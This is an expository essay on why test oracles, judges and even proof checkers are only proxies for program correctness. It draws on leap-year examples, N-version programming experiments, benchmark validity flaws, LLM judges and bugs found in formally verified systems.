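# Proxy measures in evaluation, and why an audited oracle is still only a proxy for correctness

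## What an evaluator measures and what it stands in for

Evaluation tests whether something has a property that people care about, such as whether a program does what its users need or whether a drug lengthens patients' lives. This is the target property. Evaluators can seldom observe it directly, so they measure a proxy, which can agree with the target property in most cases and differ from it in some. An oracle is whatever decides whether a particular output counts as right, and it can be a list of answers, a human judge or another program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle's decision to accept or reject an output is called the verdict.

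The short function isLeapYear, used in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), illustrates the parts of a test. It takes a year and should return true if it is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. If a tester runs the function on 1900 and gets back false, then 1900 is the input, isLeapYear is the program, and false is the output. These three parts are easy to set up. The test also needs an oracle, which decides whether false is the right answer. Here the oracle might be one line of a table that pairs 1900 with false.

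Whoever wrote that line needed a source for the answer, and for leap years an almanac will do. Mughal and Bilal point out that for most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

### From a need to a score

The score an evaluator publishes is several substitutions away from what users need. A written specification stands in for the need, a handful of test inputs stands in for everything the specification covers, the oracle's verdicts stand in for whether the program actually succeeds on those inputs, and the score stands in for the verdicts. Any one of these substitutions can fail while the others work, and the leap-year function is small enough to show each failure separately.

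A specification is an explicit statement of what counts as right, and even one as well established as the calendar rule for leap years can be wrong for a particular program. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains why Excel breaks that rule on purpose. An earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, treated 1900 as a leap year, and Excel copied the error so that both programs could number dates the same way and users could move worksheets between them. Correcting the error now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day, while leaving it makes only some weekdays before 1 March 1900 wrong. A leap-year function meant to work inside that date system should therefore return true for 1900. A tester who used the calendar rule as the specification would approve a function that returns false, even if they chose sensible years, copied the answers accurately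 and counted correctly.

In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) use "specification" only for the software's true requirements, which are an ideal. They warn that the written requirements quite likely differ from this ideal. People usually call the written document the specification, which makes the difference easy to overlook.

Now suppose the calendar rule is what users want, but the program has a common bug and checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It still gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is a leap year. A tester could run all 199 years and see 199 passes. The specification and every verdict would be correct, but the program would still be wrong for 1900 and 2100, which nobody tested.

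Suppose the tester does try 1900, but shares the programmer's belief that every fourth year is a leap year and so enters true in the table. The faulty program returns true, and the oracle accepts it. The specification is right and 1900 is a well-chosen input, but the verdict is wrong because the table departs from the specification.

The score can mislead even when every verdict is right. Over the 400 years from 1801 to 2200, the faulty program errs only on 1900, 2100 and 2200, so it scores 397 out of 400, or 99.25%. Another program that errs only on 2024, 2025 and 2026 gets the same score. A clinic booking appointments in those three years could use the first program but not the second, and it couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

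### False accepts and false rejects

The verdict on an output and the truth about it can combine in four ways. Each letter is the number of outputs in that cell.

| | Output has the target property | Output lacks the target property |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle accepts | correct accept (*a*) | false accept (*b*) |
| Oracle rejects | false reject (*c*) | correct reject (*d*) |

The false accept rate is *b*/(*b* + *d*), the share of wrong outputs that the oracle accepts. The false reject rate is *c*/(*a* + *c*), the share of right outputs that it rejects. Readers often confuse the false accept rate with *b*/(*a* + *b*), the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. That share depends on how many outputs were wrong to begin with, so it can differ between programs even with the same oracle.

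An oracle can accept a faulty program or reject an adequate one, and both errors are ordinary. On the software-testing site DevelopSense, Michael Bolton imagines a calculator that answers 2 + 2 with 4 but displays it in white on a white background. An oracle that checks only the returned value would accept this, although the user can't see the answer. Staats and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which an oracle expects 1⅓ and rejects a program for returning 1.3334, even though that is accurate enough for the application.

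Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle *D* with a "ground truth" oracle *G*, which always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if every output it accepts is one that *G* accepts (*D* ⇒ *G*), so there are no false accepts. It is complete if it accepts everything that *G* accepts (*G* ⇒ *D*), so there are no false rejects. Neither property is worth much alone, since an oracle can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. Staats and colleagues add that practical oracles are rarely sound, because an oracle often observes only some of a program's outputs and misses any fault in the others. The common assumption that a program is at least correct on the tests it has passed holds only if the oracle is sound.

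Inspectors of physical goods use the same table. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, says an item conforms if the true value of a property, such as the length of a gauge block or the concentration of mercury in waste water, lies within set limits. The inspector has only a measured value. Metrologists call the chance of passing a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk, after the party each error harms.

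A reader cannot tell from a score alone which error an oracle makes. In this example, three programs each produce 1,000 outputs, and each program's score is the number of outputs its own oracle accepts.

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are really right | 500 | 700 | 600 |
| False accepts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False rejects | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Score | 600 | 600 | 600 |
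| False accept rate | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| False reject rate | 0% | 14.3% | 16.7% |

A and B both score 600, although A has only 500 right outputs and B has 700. A's oracle accepts 100 wrong outputs, while B's rejects 100 right ones. A user who picks an accepted output therefore has a one-in-six chance of getting a wrong one from A and no chance of getting one from B. (A and B can tie only because they have separate sets of outputs. On a shared set, an oracle whose only errors are false accepts must score above the true count, and one whose only errors are false rejects must score below it.) C's score equals its true count even though 200 of its verdicts are wrong.

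### Three questions inside "the tests are correct"

Calling a set of tests correct can mean that the oracle follows its own rule, that the rule captures the target property, or that the tested cases represent the cases that matter. Settling one of these claims does not settle the other two.

*Does the oracle follow its own rule?* This depends on how well the oracle is built. The table with the wrong entry for 1900 does not follow its rule, and neither does a test that accepts an output on Monday and rejects the identical output on Tuesday. Repeating the evaluation will expose the unstable test but not the wrong entry, which produces the same mistake every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, treats this kind of reliability as necessary but not sufficient, because a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) can reproduce its score perfectly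 and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

An oracle can apply its rule without error and still misjudge correctness if the rule doesn't capture the target property. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that a checker which looks for the right answer anywhere in a reply can pass a reply that lists every possible answer. They also examined τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer requests. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent should recognise this and refuse. But the grading also counted an empty response as a success on these tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a problem of "task validity", their requirement that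 an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question. They use "outcome validity" for whether a positive result truly indicates that the agent completed the task.

Anyone can check a leap-year rule against a calendar, but "reasoning" and "bias" have no comparable reference. Evaluating them raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the formal study of construct validity to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things nobody can verify directly, such as personality. One approach is to check which other scores a score correlates with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tried this on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, which its makers present as a test of bias. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ resembled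 rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ may therefore measure reasoning. The correlation alone cannot establish that, because the other bias benchmarks might be the ones that fail to measure bias, but it is a good reason not to rely on BBQ's label.

The tested cases may not represent the cases that matter, even when the rule is perfect and every verdict is right, as with the 199 years that happened to contain no trap. *Measuring what Matters* uses the term "content validity" to mean that the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, notes that in machine learning the data serve as the oracle, and gives the example of a survey that samples only voters with landline telephones. Every recorded answer may be accurate, but the sample still misrepresents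 the electorate.

Adding more test cases does not help if they all miss the same behavior. Programmers often test code by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted version on thousands of random inputs. The function relu returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a million negative inputs cannot distinguish a correct relu from a program that always returns zero. Zhu and colleagues estimated that gaps in this kind of random testing led KernelBench, a benchmark for generated code, to overstate the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Weak sampling is also common. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, the review behind *Measuring what Matters* found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which uses cases that are easy to get.

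### Evidence of correctness

A proxy may be useful, even excellent, but agreement with it is only evidence of correctness.

An accept verdict is evidence that an output is right, meaning it makes that more probable, whenever the oracle accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of those two frequencies, (1 − false reject rate) / (false accept rate), and the verdict multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. If an oracle has a false reject rate of 5% and a false accept rate of 1%, the ratio is 95. If half of a program's outputs are right, an accepted output is then right with a probability of about 99%. If only one output in a hundred is right, the probability is about 49%.

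DevelopSense takes the stricter view that passing tests can support the idea that a program works, but no number of them can prove it. This goes a little too far for isLeapYear, because a tester can run a simple deterministic function on every year up to 9999 and compare each output with the calendar rule. If the comparison is sound, this proves whether the function and the rule agree over that range. It doesn't establish that the calendar rule was the right requirement, and Excel's users show that it may not have been.

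A result is not a proxy when the evaluation procedure defines the quality being measured. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that construct validation is involved whenever testers interpret a test as a measure of some quality that is not "operationally defined". Barr and colleagues allow for a similar position about people, since one could hold that correctness is whatever the human judge decides, in which case the judge cannot be wrong. For example, if a contract pays a programmer only for passing a named set of tests, then passing is the target property for the purpose of payment. But the tests are still a proxy for what the customer who has to run the program wants to know.

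## Where an oracle gets its right answers

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, that often nobody can tell whether a program's output is right, even though testing seems to require it. Barr and colleagues quote one of her examples, a program that people write because they don't know the answer. For instance, an engineer who writes software to predict how a new bridge will sway can't look up the sway to check the result. She can run the software and get numbers, but she has no practical way to decide whether they are right.

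Testers get by with substitutes. In a 2015 survey, Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications into four groups by what the tester has to work with. Specified oracles (317 publications) judge a program against a formal specification. Derived oracles (245) take the expected behaviour from another source, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. Implicit oracles (76) rely on knowledge that applies to nearly every program, such as that it shouldn't crash. The other 56 publications cover cases where no automated oracle exists and a person has to judge.

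Mughal and Bilal instead sort oracles by what a tester would point to if someone challenged the verdict, which they call the source of the oracle's authority. The same line of code can encode a written requirement in one test and a language model's guess in another. The table applies their seven sources to the leap-year function's answer for 1900. The last column shows how many of the 83 studies they reviewed have each source as their main one. All 83 studies use language models to write, act as or check oracles.

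| Source of authority | What the tester would point to for 1900 | Category in the 2015 survey | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | the written calendar rule | specified | 35 |
| Current program | what the code, or its existing tests, do now | derived | 17 |
| Language model's own knowledge | what the model learned in training | none | 17 |
| Person | someone's decision or criteria | human | 7 |
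| Separate program | another leap-year function | derived | 5 |
| Previous version | what the last release returned | derived | 2 |
| General knowledge of failures | the function did not crash | implicit | 0 |

Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of an oracle's right answers limits how far anyone should trust its verdicts. Their argument is conceptual, and they present no measurements. They also concede that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program. But it is still worth asking where any oracle gets its right answers, because each source has errors that it cannot reveal.

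### Worked answers and reference programs

The simplest oracle is a worked answer, like the table entry for 1900. It cannot reveal a mistake in the answer itself.

Even a tester who knows the right answer can write a check that also accepts a wrong one. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) gives the example of a product database in which each new product should start with an empty list of suppliers. The Python test checks that "not locs" is true, where "locs" is the list. But "not locs" is true both for an empty list and for a missing value, so the test passes even if the program never creates the list.

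A formal specification can replace worked answers, and a proof checker can then check the program for every input at once, though only against that specification. But MacIver says in *(Some of) my problems with correctness research* that the overwhelming majority of software has little or no specification. He develops Hypothesis, a tool that generates test inputs, and his solution is to have its users write the oracle. In his experience, developers dislike inventing inputs but don't mind stating what the program should do.

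A second program can save the tester from working out answers by hand. Davis and Weyuker called this second program a pseudo-oracle. Another team writes it independently, perhaps in another programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and accepts the output if they agree. If they disagree, the tester has to investigate which program is at fault. If both contain the same fault, they can agree on a wrong output, and the tester will accept it.

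Often the second program is the previous version of the first. A test suite built this way catches changes in behaviour, which programmers call regressions. Harman and colleagues describe a "Regression Only Trap", in which no test can catch a fault that is already there because every test must pass on the current code. MacIver doubts that he has ever needed a tool that assumes current behaviour is correct. A commenter on his post answers with the cases of a programmer who has to reorganise old code before understanding what it is for and a company whose customers' programs rely on undocumented behaviour. In both cases the tester wants the behaviour to stay the same, so the old version is the right reference even where it is wrong by every other standard.

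### Agreement among independent programs

If one reference program can be wrong, one remedy is to use several and trust the majority. Engineers of safety-critical systems call this N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same requirements, the system runs all of them, and a voter picks the most common output.

Using several versions of a program is appealing because unrelated failures rarely coincide. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, any given pair fails together on one input in a million. There are three pairs, so two or more programs fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some engineers also proposed using agreement as a test oracle. They would run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and assume the output was right whenever the two matched, so nobody would have to work out the correct answers.

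All of this depends on the failures being unrelated. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, journal version 1986) tested that assumption. Two earlier experiments could not test it because they counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same requirements document. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared.

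Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program, the "gold" version, which an earlier project had run on several million test cases. On each input they compared 241 results from each program with the gold version's and counted any difference as a failure. In the earlier project, programs that did equivalent calculations in a different order had produced slightly different numbers and had seemed to fail. To avoid such false rejects, Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision.

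The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

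Their counts also let us estimate how this affects a vote. On average, a program failed on 702 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, two or more of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about one input. In the data, the average is about 37. That is an upper limit on how often a wrong answer could win the vote, because two programs can fail on the same input in different ways. Voting would still have removed most failures, but it could have been dozens of times less reliable than if failures were independent.

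Knight and Leveson suggest that people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Shared teaching doesn't explain the result, since the common faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. They also didn't find the requirements document to blame. One fault concerned how to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

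The gold program was only a reference. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that all 28 versions might share a fault that the experiment could not detect, though any such fault would strengthen their conclusion. The experiment covered one problem and short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. Proponents of N-version programming still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues more generally that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

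Cost used to limit how many versions people wrote. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to produce. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs from a single model as the weakest kind, below agreement among existing programs from different origins. This seems right, since even the students, who had different educations and work experience, made the same mistakes.

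### Panel agreement and semantic truth

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of checking a test that researchers often conflate. They asked two small language models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, to write tests, each with an input and an expected output, for programming-contest problems. For each of 114 problems, they also used a panel of three programs that a contest platform had accepted.

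The first check is whether the model's own expected output is right. Liang and colleagues compared the model's answer with the output of the panel's three accepted programs, using only inputs on which all three ran and agreed. The answers matched 27.79% of the time for the older model and 50.12% for the newer one. They describe this as a measure of "panel agreement, not semantic truth". Contest platforms such as AtCoder accept a program when it passes their own tests, so the panel depends on another oracle that may need auditing.

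The second check, a common shortcut, is to discard the model's answer and use the output of one accepted program instead. This deals with wrong answers but not with invalid inputs. If a problem guarantees that a list will contain at least one number, a program doesn't have to handle an empty list. One accepted program might return zero for it and another might crash. A test that requires zero will then wrongly fail submissions that do anything else with an empty list.

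Liang and colleagues compared the models' original tests with an "evolved" set that added altered versions of the same inputs, and measured the share of faulty submissions each set caught. With one accepted program as the oracle, the evolved tests appeared to catch 11.58 and 12.57 percentage points more for the two models. The third check removed every test on which another accepted program failed or gave a different output, and the gains shrank to 2.12 and 2.18 points. On a separate group of 142 problems, gains of 10.58 and 13.38 points disappeared.

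The panel was a better oracle than the single program, but it still rejected some valid inputs. Two doctoral students in software engineering examined 300 of the rejected inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. When the sample is weighted to represent all the rejected inputs, both students judged 94.41% invalid and 3.60% valid. Because they did not examine inputs on which the panel had agreed, their review gives no estimate of how often three accepted programs share the same wrong answer, which is the error that Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to worry about.

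### Relations between outputs

A tester who has neither answers nor a second program may still know how one output should relate to another. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. The tester may not know the value for 0.3, but multiplying it by the value for −0.3 must give 1. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. They run the program two or more times and reject it if the outputs break the rule.

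The method also works outside mathematics. A search for pages containing either of two words should return at least as many pages as a search for one of them. A tester can check this without knowing the correct list of pages, so the method is useful for Weyuker's non-testable programs.

A metamorphic relation cannot reveal an error that preserves it. A program that computes 2ˣ instead of eˣ passes the multiplication test, and so does one that returns 1 for everything. A different relation may expose an error that the first one misses. For example, the calendar repeats every 400 years, so the leap-year function should give the same answer for a year and the year 400 years later. The faulty program that checks only for divisibility by 4 satisfies this relation for every year. But any 400 consecutive years should also contain 97 leap years, and the faulty program labels 100 as leap years. This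 second relation exposes the fault, although it doesn't show which years are wrong.

Finding good relations is the hard part. Barr and colleagues note that people usually work them out by inspecting the program's code. A tester who does this may mistake something the program happens to do for something it ought to do.

### People and models as judges

When no other oracle is available, a person judges whether the output is correct. People can draw on expectations and background knowledge that nobody has written down, but they are slow and can miss or misunderstand problems. How well they judge also depends on the form of the test. In one set of case studies that Barr and colleagues cite, people judged outputs faster and more accurately when the test inputs looked like real words than when they were arbitrary generated strings.

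People are also bad at telling a program's accidental behaviour from its intended behaviour. The tool Daikon monitors a program as it runs and proposes rules that the program's variables seem to obey. Some of these rules are incorrect because they hold only by coincidence in the monitored runs. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

Language models can now act as judges, an approach researchers call "LLM as a judge". Mughal and Bilal point out that the term describes only how an oracle reaches its verdict. One model may compare an output with a written requirement, while another relies only on what it learned in training. In the second case, someone who disputes the verdict has nothing independent to check it against. The model also can't be expected to detect an error that follows from its own misconception, and if the same model wrote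 the program, the program may well reflect that misconception.

Mughal and Bilal measured the errors of one model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, during their own review. The task was to decide which research papers met written criteria, so the error rates don't carry over to judging software, but the comparison with experts is unusually complete. The model read the titles and abstracts of 2,245 papers, kept 178 and excluded 2,067. Two researchers then judged all 178 kept papers and a sample of 207 excluded ones, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's, and resolved their disagreements to form a consensus.

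The consensus rejected 64 (36%) of the 178 papers the model had kept. Many of these false accepts were by design, because the model had instructions to keep any paper it could not confidently exclude. Only one of the 207 sampled exclusions was a mistake.

Mughal and Bilal report that the model found 114 of the 115 relevant papers in the set they checked, or 99.1%. That figure overstates the model's performance because the set contained every paper it had kept but only a tenth of those it had excluded. The model had wrongly excluded one of the 207 excluded papers in the set, which suggests about ten such mistakes among all 2,067. On that estimate, it found about 114 of 124 relevant papers, or 92%. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single observed mistake. Mughal and Bilal's own upper estimate is about 50 further misses among the unchecked papers, which would lower the figure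 to 69%.

The experts were also an imperfect standard. They agreed with each other on 90.4% of the decisions to keep or exclude a paper. Of the 114 papers they kept whose full texts were available, only 54 qualified. Most of the others failed a criterion that Mughal and Bilal say nobody can apply reliably from a title and abstract. The model and the experts had worked from the same limited information, so their agreement on these papers was weak evidence that either was right.

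### When people want different things

In the cases so far, there was always a right answer, even if nobody knew it. Harman and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle. They argue that building software is partly a social process, and that different engineers and users may have different ideas of what is correct. On a platform where users interact, these ideas can even contradict each other. For example, the sender of a message may want to know when the recipient has read it, while the recipient wants to keep that private.

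What people want also changes. DevelopSense's *Oracles and The Right Answer* uses 61 plus 45 as an example. Ordinary arithmetic gives 106, but many older systems stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so they correctly displayed 06. By the late 1990s the same display had become a fault. The post concludes that an oracle can supply "a right answer" for some context but never "the right answer".

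Harman and colleagues let the engineer who wrote a code change decide whether a test's alarm is acceptable. Their false-alarm rate includes every alarm the engineer rejects, even a correct one, because it still took up the engineer's time. This is a sensible way to judge whether engineers will put up with a testing tool, but it is less reliable as a standard of correctness, since the engineer may hold the same mistaken belief that caused the fault.

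An answer is correct only relative to a requirement. In the Excel example, the right answer for 1900 depends on the date system, but it isn't a matter of opinion once the program's date system is specified. If two oracles disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be based on different requirements. Running more tests will not settle which, so someone has to ask the people who will use the program.

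Many errors are errors regardless of whose requirement it is. The students who forgot the 180-degree case were trying to detect three points in a row and sometimes failed. If someone had shown them the points, they would presumably have agreed that the output was wrong.

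## Whether a proof checker is a perfect oracle

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that a sorting program works on every list also covers the lists nobody tested. An oracle that required such a proof would apparently never accept a wrong program, unlike every other oracle, so it would be more than a proxy for correctness.

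### The case for proofs

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (2026) that benchmarks for AI-written code should require proofs. They begin with the limits of testing. If a program fails on a share ε of its possible inputs, it passes *k* tests on randomly drawn inputs with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 therefore has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. It would take about 30,000 tests to push that chance below 5%, and a program that fails on one input in a million would still pass all of those 97% of the time.

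Testers rarely choose inputs purely at random, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that well-chosen tests do better against known kinds of bug. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on probability, is that unless a finite suite covers every possible input, a program can be right on all the tested inputs and wrong on another. Programmers write such programs by accident. For example, Java's standard binary search found the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. This fails when the sum exceeds the largest number the program can store, but for nearly a decade no test used an array large enough to cause that.

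Some properties of programs can't be tested automatically in every case. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s, for example, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. A proof checker avoids this limit because it only has to confirm an argument that someone has supplied about one program.

A few lines of reasoning can prove that a program finishes on every possible input. The computer scientist W. D. Maurer gave an example in a reader's letter published in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). A program sorts 100 numbers by moving along the list. If two neighbours are in order, it steps forward. If they aren't, it swaps them and steps back, or forward if it is already at the start. Its position *I* moves both up and down, so it isn't obvious that the program ever finishes. Let *U* be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order.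 The quantity 2*U* − *I* + 99 falls at every step. A step forward without a swap lowers it by 1. A swap lowers *U* by 1, so the quantity falls by 1 if the program then steps back and by 3 if it steps forward. The quantity starts at 9,998 at most and can't go below zero, so the program must stop within 10,000 steps, whatever the list.

Requiring proofs can also produce many false rejects. Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Each model wrote a program for each task. If the program passed its tests, the model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 attempts to prove it wrong. On the 189 tasks of the Verina benchmark, 142 of Claude's programs passed the tests, but Claude proved only 29 of them correct. GPT-5.1 proved 35 of 136. On a second benchmark, VeriBench, each model proved just one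 program correct.

Neither model proved any program wrong that had passed its tests, and Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproven programs are probably correct. The experiment therefore shows that a proof requirement would probably have rejected many correct programs from these two models, but it doesn't show that the tests accepted bad code. With better provers, the requirement would reject fewer correct programs.

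### What the sorting program has to satisfy

A proof of correctness establishes that whenever an input *x* meets a condition *P*, the program's output *f*(*x*) has a property *Q*, or ∀*x*: *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)). People have to choose *P* and *Q*, which together make up the specification. The proof also rests on assumptions, including that the checker applies its rules properly, the compiler translates the program faithfully, and the machine and its other software behave as expected.

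Choosing *Q* is harder than it looks, even for sorting. Brown University's *CS1950Y Lecture 1* (2018) asks students to work out what a program that sorts records by name must do. The lecture is about testing, but the same requirements could serve as a specification for a proof. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those above it and gives an incorrect program that could still satisfy them all.

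| Requirement | A program that could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | always returns an empty list |
| The input and output contain the same elements, ignoring repeats | turns A, A, B into A, B |
| The input and output have the same length | turns A, A, B into A, B, B |
| Each record appears equally often in both | reverses two different records that share a name |
| Records with the same name keep their original order | tries every possible ordering until one fits |

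An empty list is in order because it contains no two elements that are out of order. A proof checker would therefore accept a proof that the first program always produces ordered output, and the proof would be valid. Requiring the output to have the same elements as the input excludes that program, but the requirement has to be worded to account for repeated elements. The lecturer once suggested in class that comparing the lengths of the lists would be enough.

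Programmers call the last requirement stability, and whether it matters depends on the user. A clinic might list patients by arrival time and then sort them by urgency. A stable sort keeps equally urgent patients in order of arrival, but an unstable one may put later arrivals first. Even a stable sort may be useless if it is slow. Twenty records have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so a program that sorted them by checking a billion orderings a second could take 77 years.

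Amrollahi and colleagues left a similar gap on purpose. They wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software. In all six cases, the project's own tests had accepted the faulty code and the new specification excluded it. One bug was in a function that should list the derangements of a sequence, the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. Their specification requires everything the function accepts to be a derangement, but it doesn't require the function to accept every derangement. This is enough to distinguish the known bug from its repair, but a benchmark that used the specification to judge new code would accept a function that rejects everything.

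Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is still easier to review than a test suite, because it states in one place what the program should do. This seems right for sorting, where five short requirements replace an unlimited number of examples, but a reviewer also has to notice any missing requirement.

### The dispute over program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was bound to fail. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as others read its proof, restate it and use it in their own work. Publication alone isn't enough. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read, restate and reuse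 a 20,000-line proof about a program.

This argument is less convincing now than when it was made. Maurer replied that nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either, and that people could learn to trust a verifier in the same way. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no verifier would ever approve a sizeable real program. But engineers have since verified an operating system kernel, seL4, and a compiler, CompCert, as Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) note in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

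Their other objection, which has lasted, is that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". Maurer defended verification but agreed on this point. He distinguished between programs that don't meet their specifications and specifications that don't capture what users need, and said that the second problem was usually more common. A verified program might send someone a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. He still thought it worth proving that a program meets its specification.

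Joshua Turner pointed out in another letter that a specification precise enough for a machine to read is much like a second program. The proof then shows that two versions of the requirement agree on every input, but like a pseudo-oracle it can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. De Millo and colleagues had made the related point that a proof is worth something only if people derive the program and the specification independently, but in practice people change each to fit the other.

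The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical thing will behave. For example, an electrical fault can make a program that has been proved correct return a wrong answer. Fetzer concluded that completely reliable verification of programs "is not even a theoretical possibility".

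Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that his reasoning would rule out useful mathematical models of anything physical, as the logician Jon Barwise reports in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He himself argued that a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of the computer, so how far the result applies to the machine depends on how well the model fits it. People usually need experience to find that out. Barwise thought the fit was unusually good for computers, because people build them and know how they work.

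Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, gives a shorter refutation. Every program satisfies a specification that is always true, and the proof takes one step, so verification is clearly possible. This answers the literal claim that verification is impossible, but it relies on a specification that places no requirements on the program.

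### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has machine-checked proofs that the servers follow certain rules for keeping the data consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, ran the servers with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

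| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | a server removed its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | servers did not have to recognise repeated requests |
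| Protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, even though they spent more than eight months on the search and specifically looked for them. That is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to get right. They found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature unverified systems.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the network or disk. For example, Chapar's servers applied an update again if the network delivered it twice, which could overwrite newer data. But one crash happened in code that Verdi's developers had generated from the verified part itself. The proof didn't cover memory use, and if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another could run out of stack memory while listing the missed requests.

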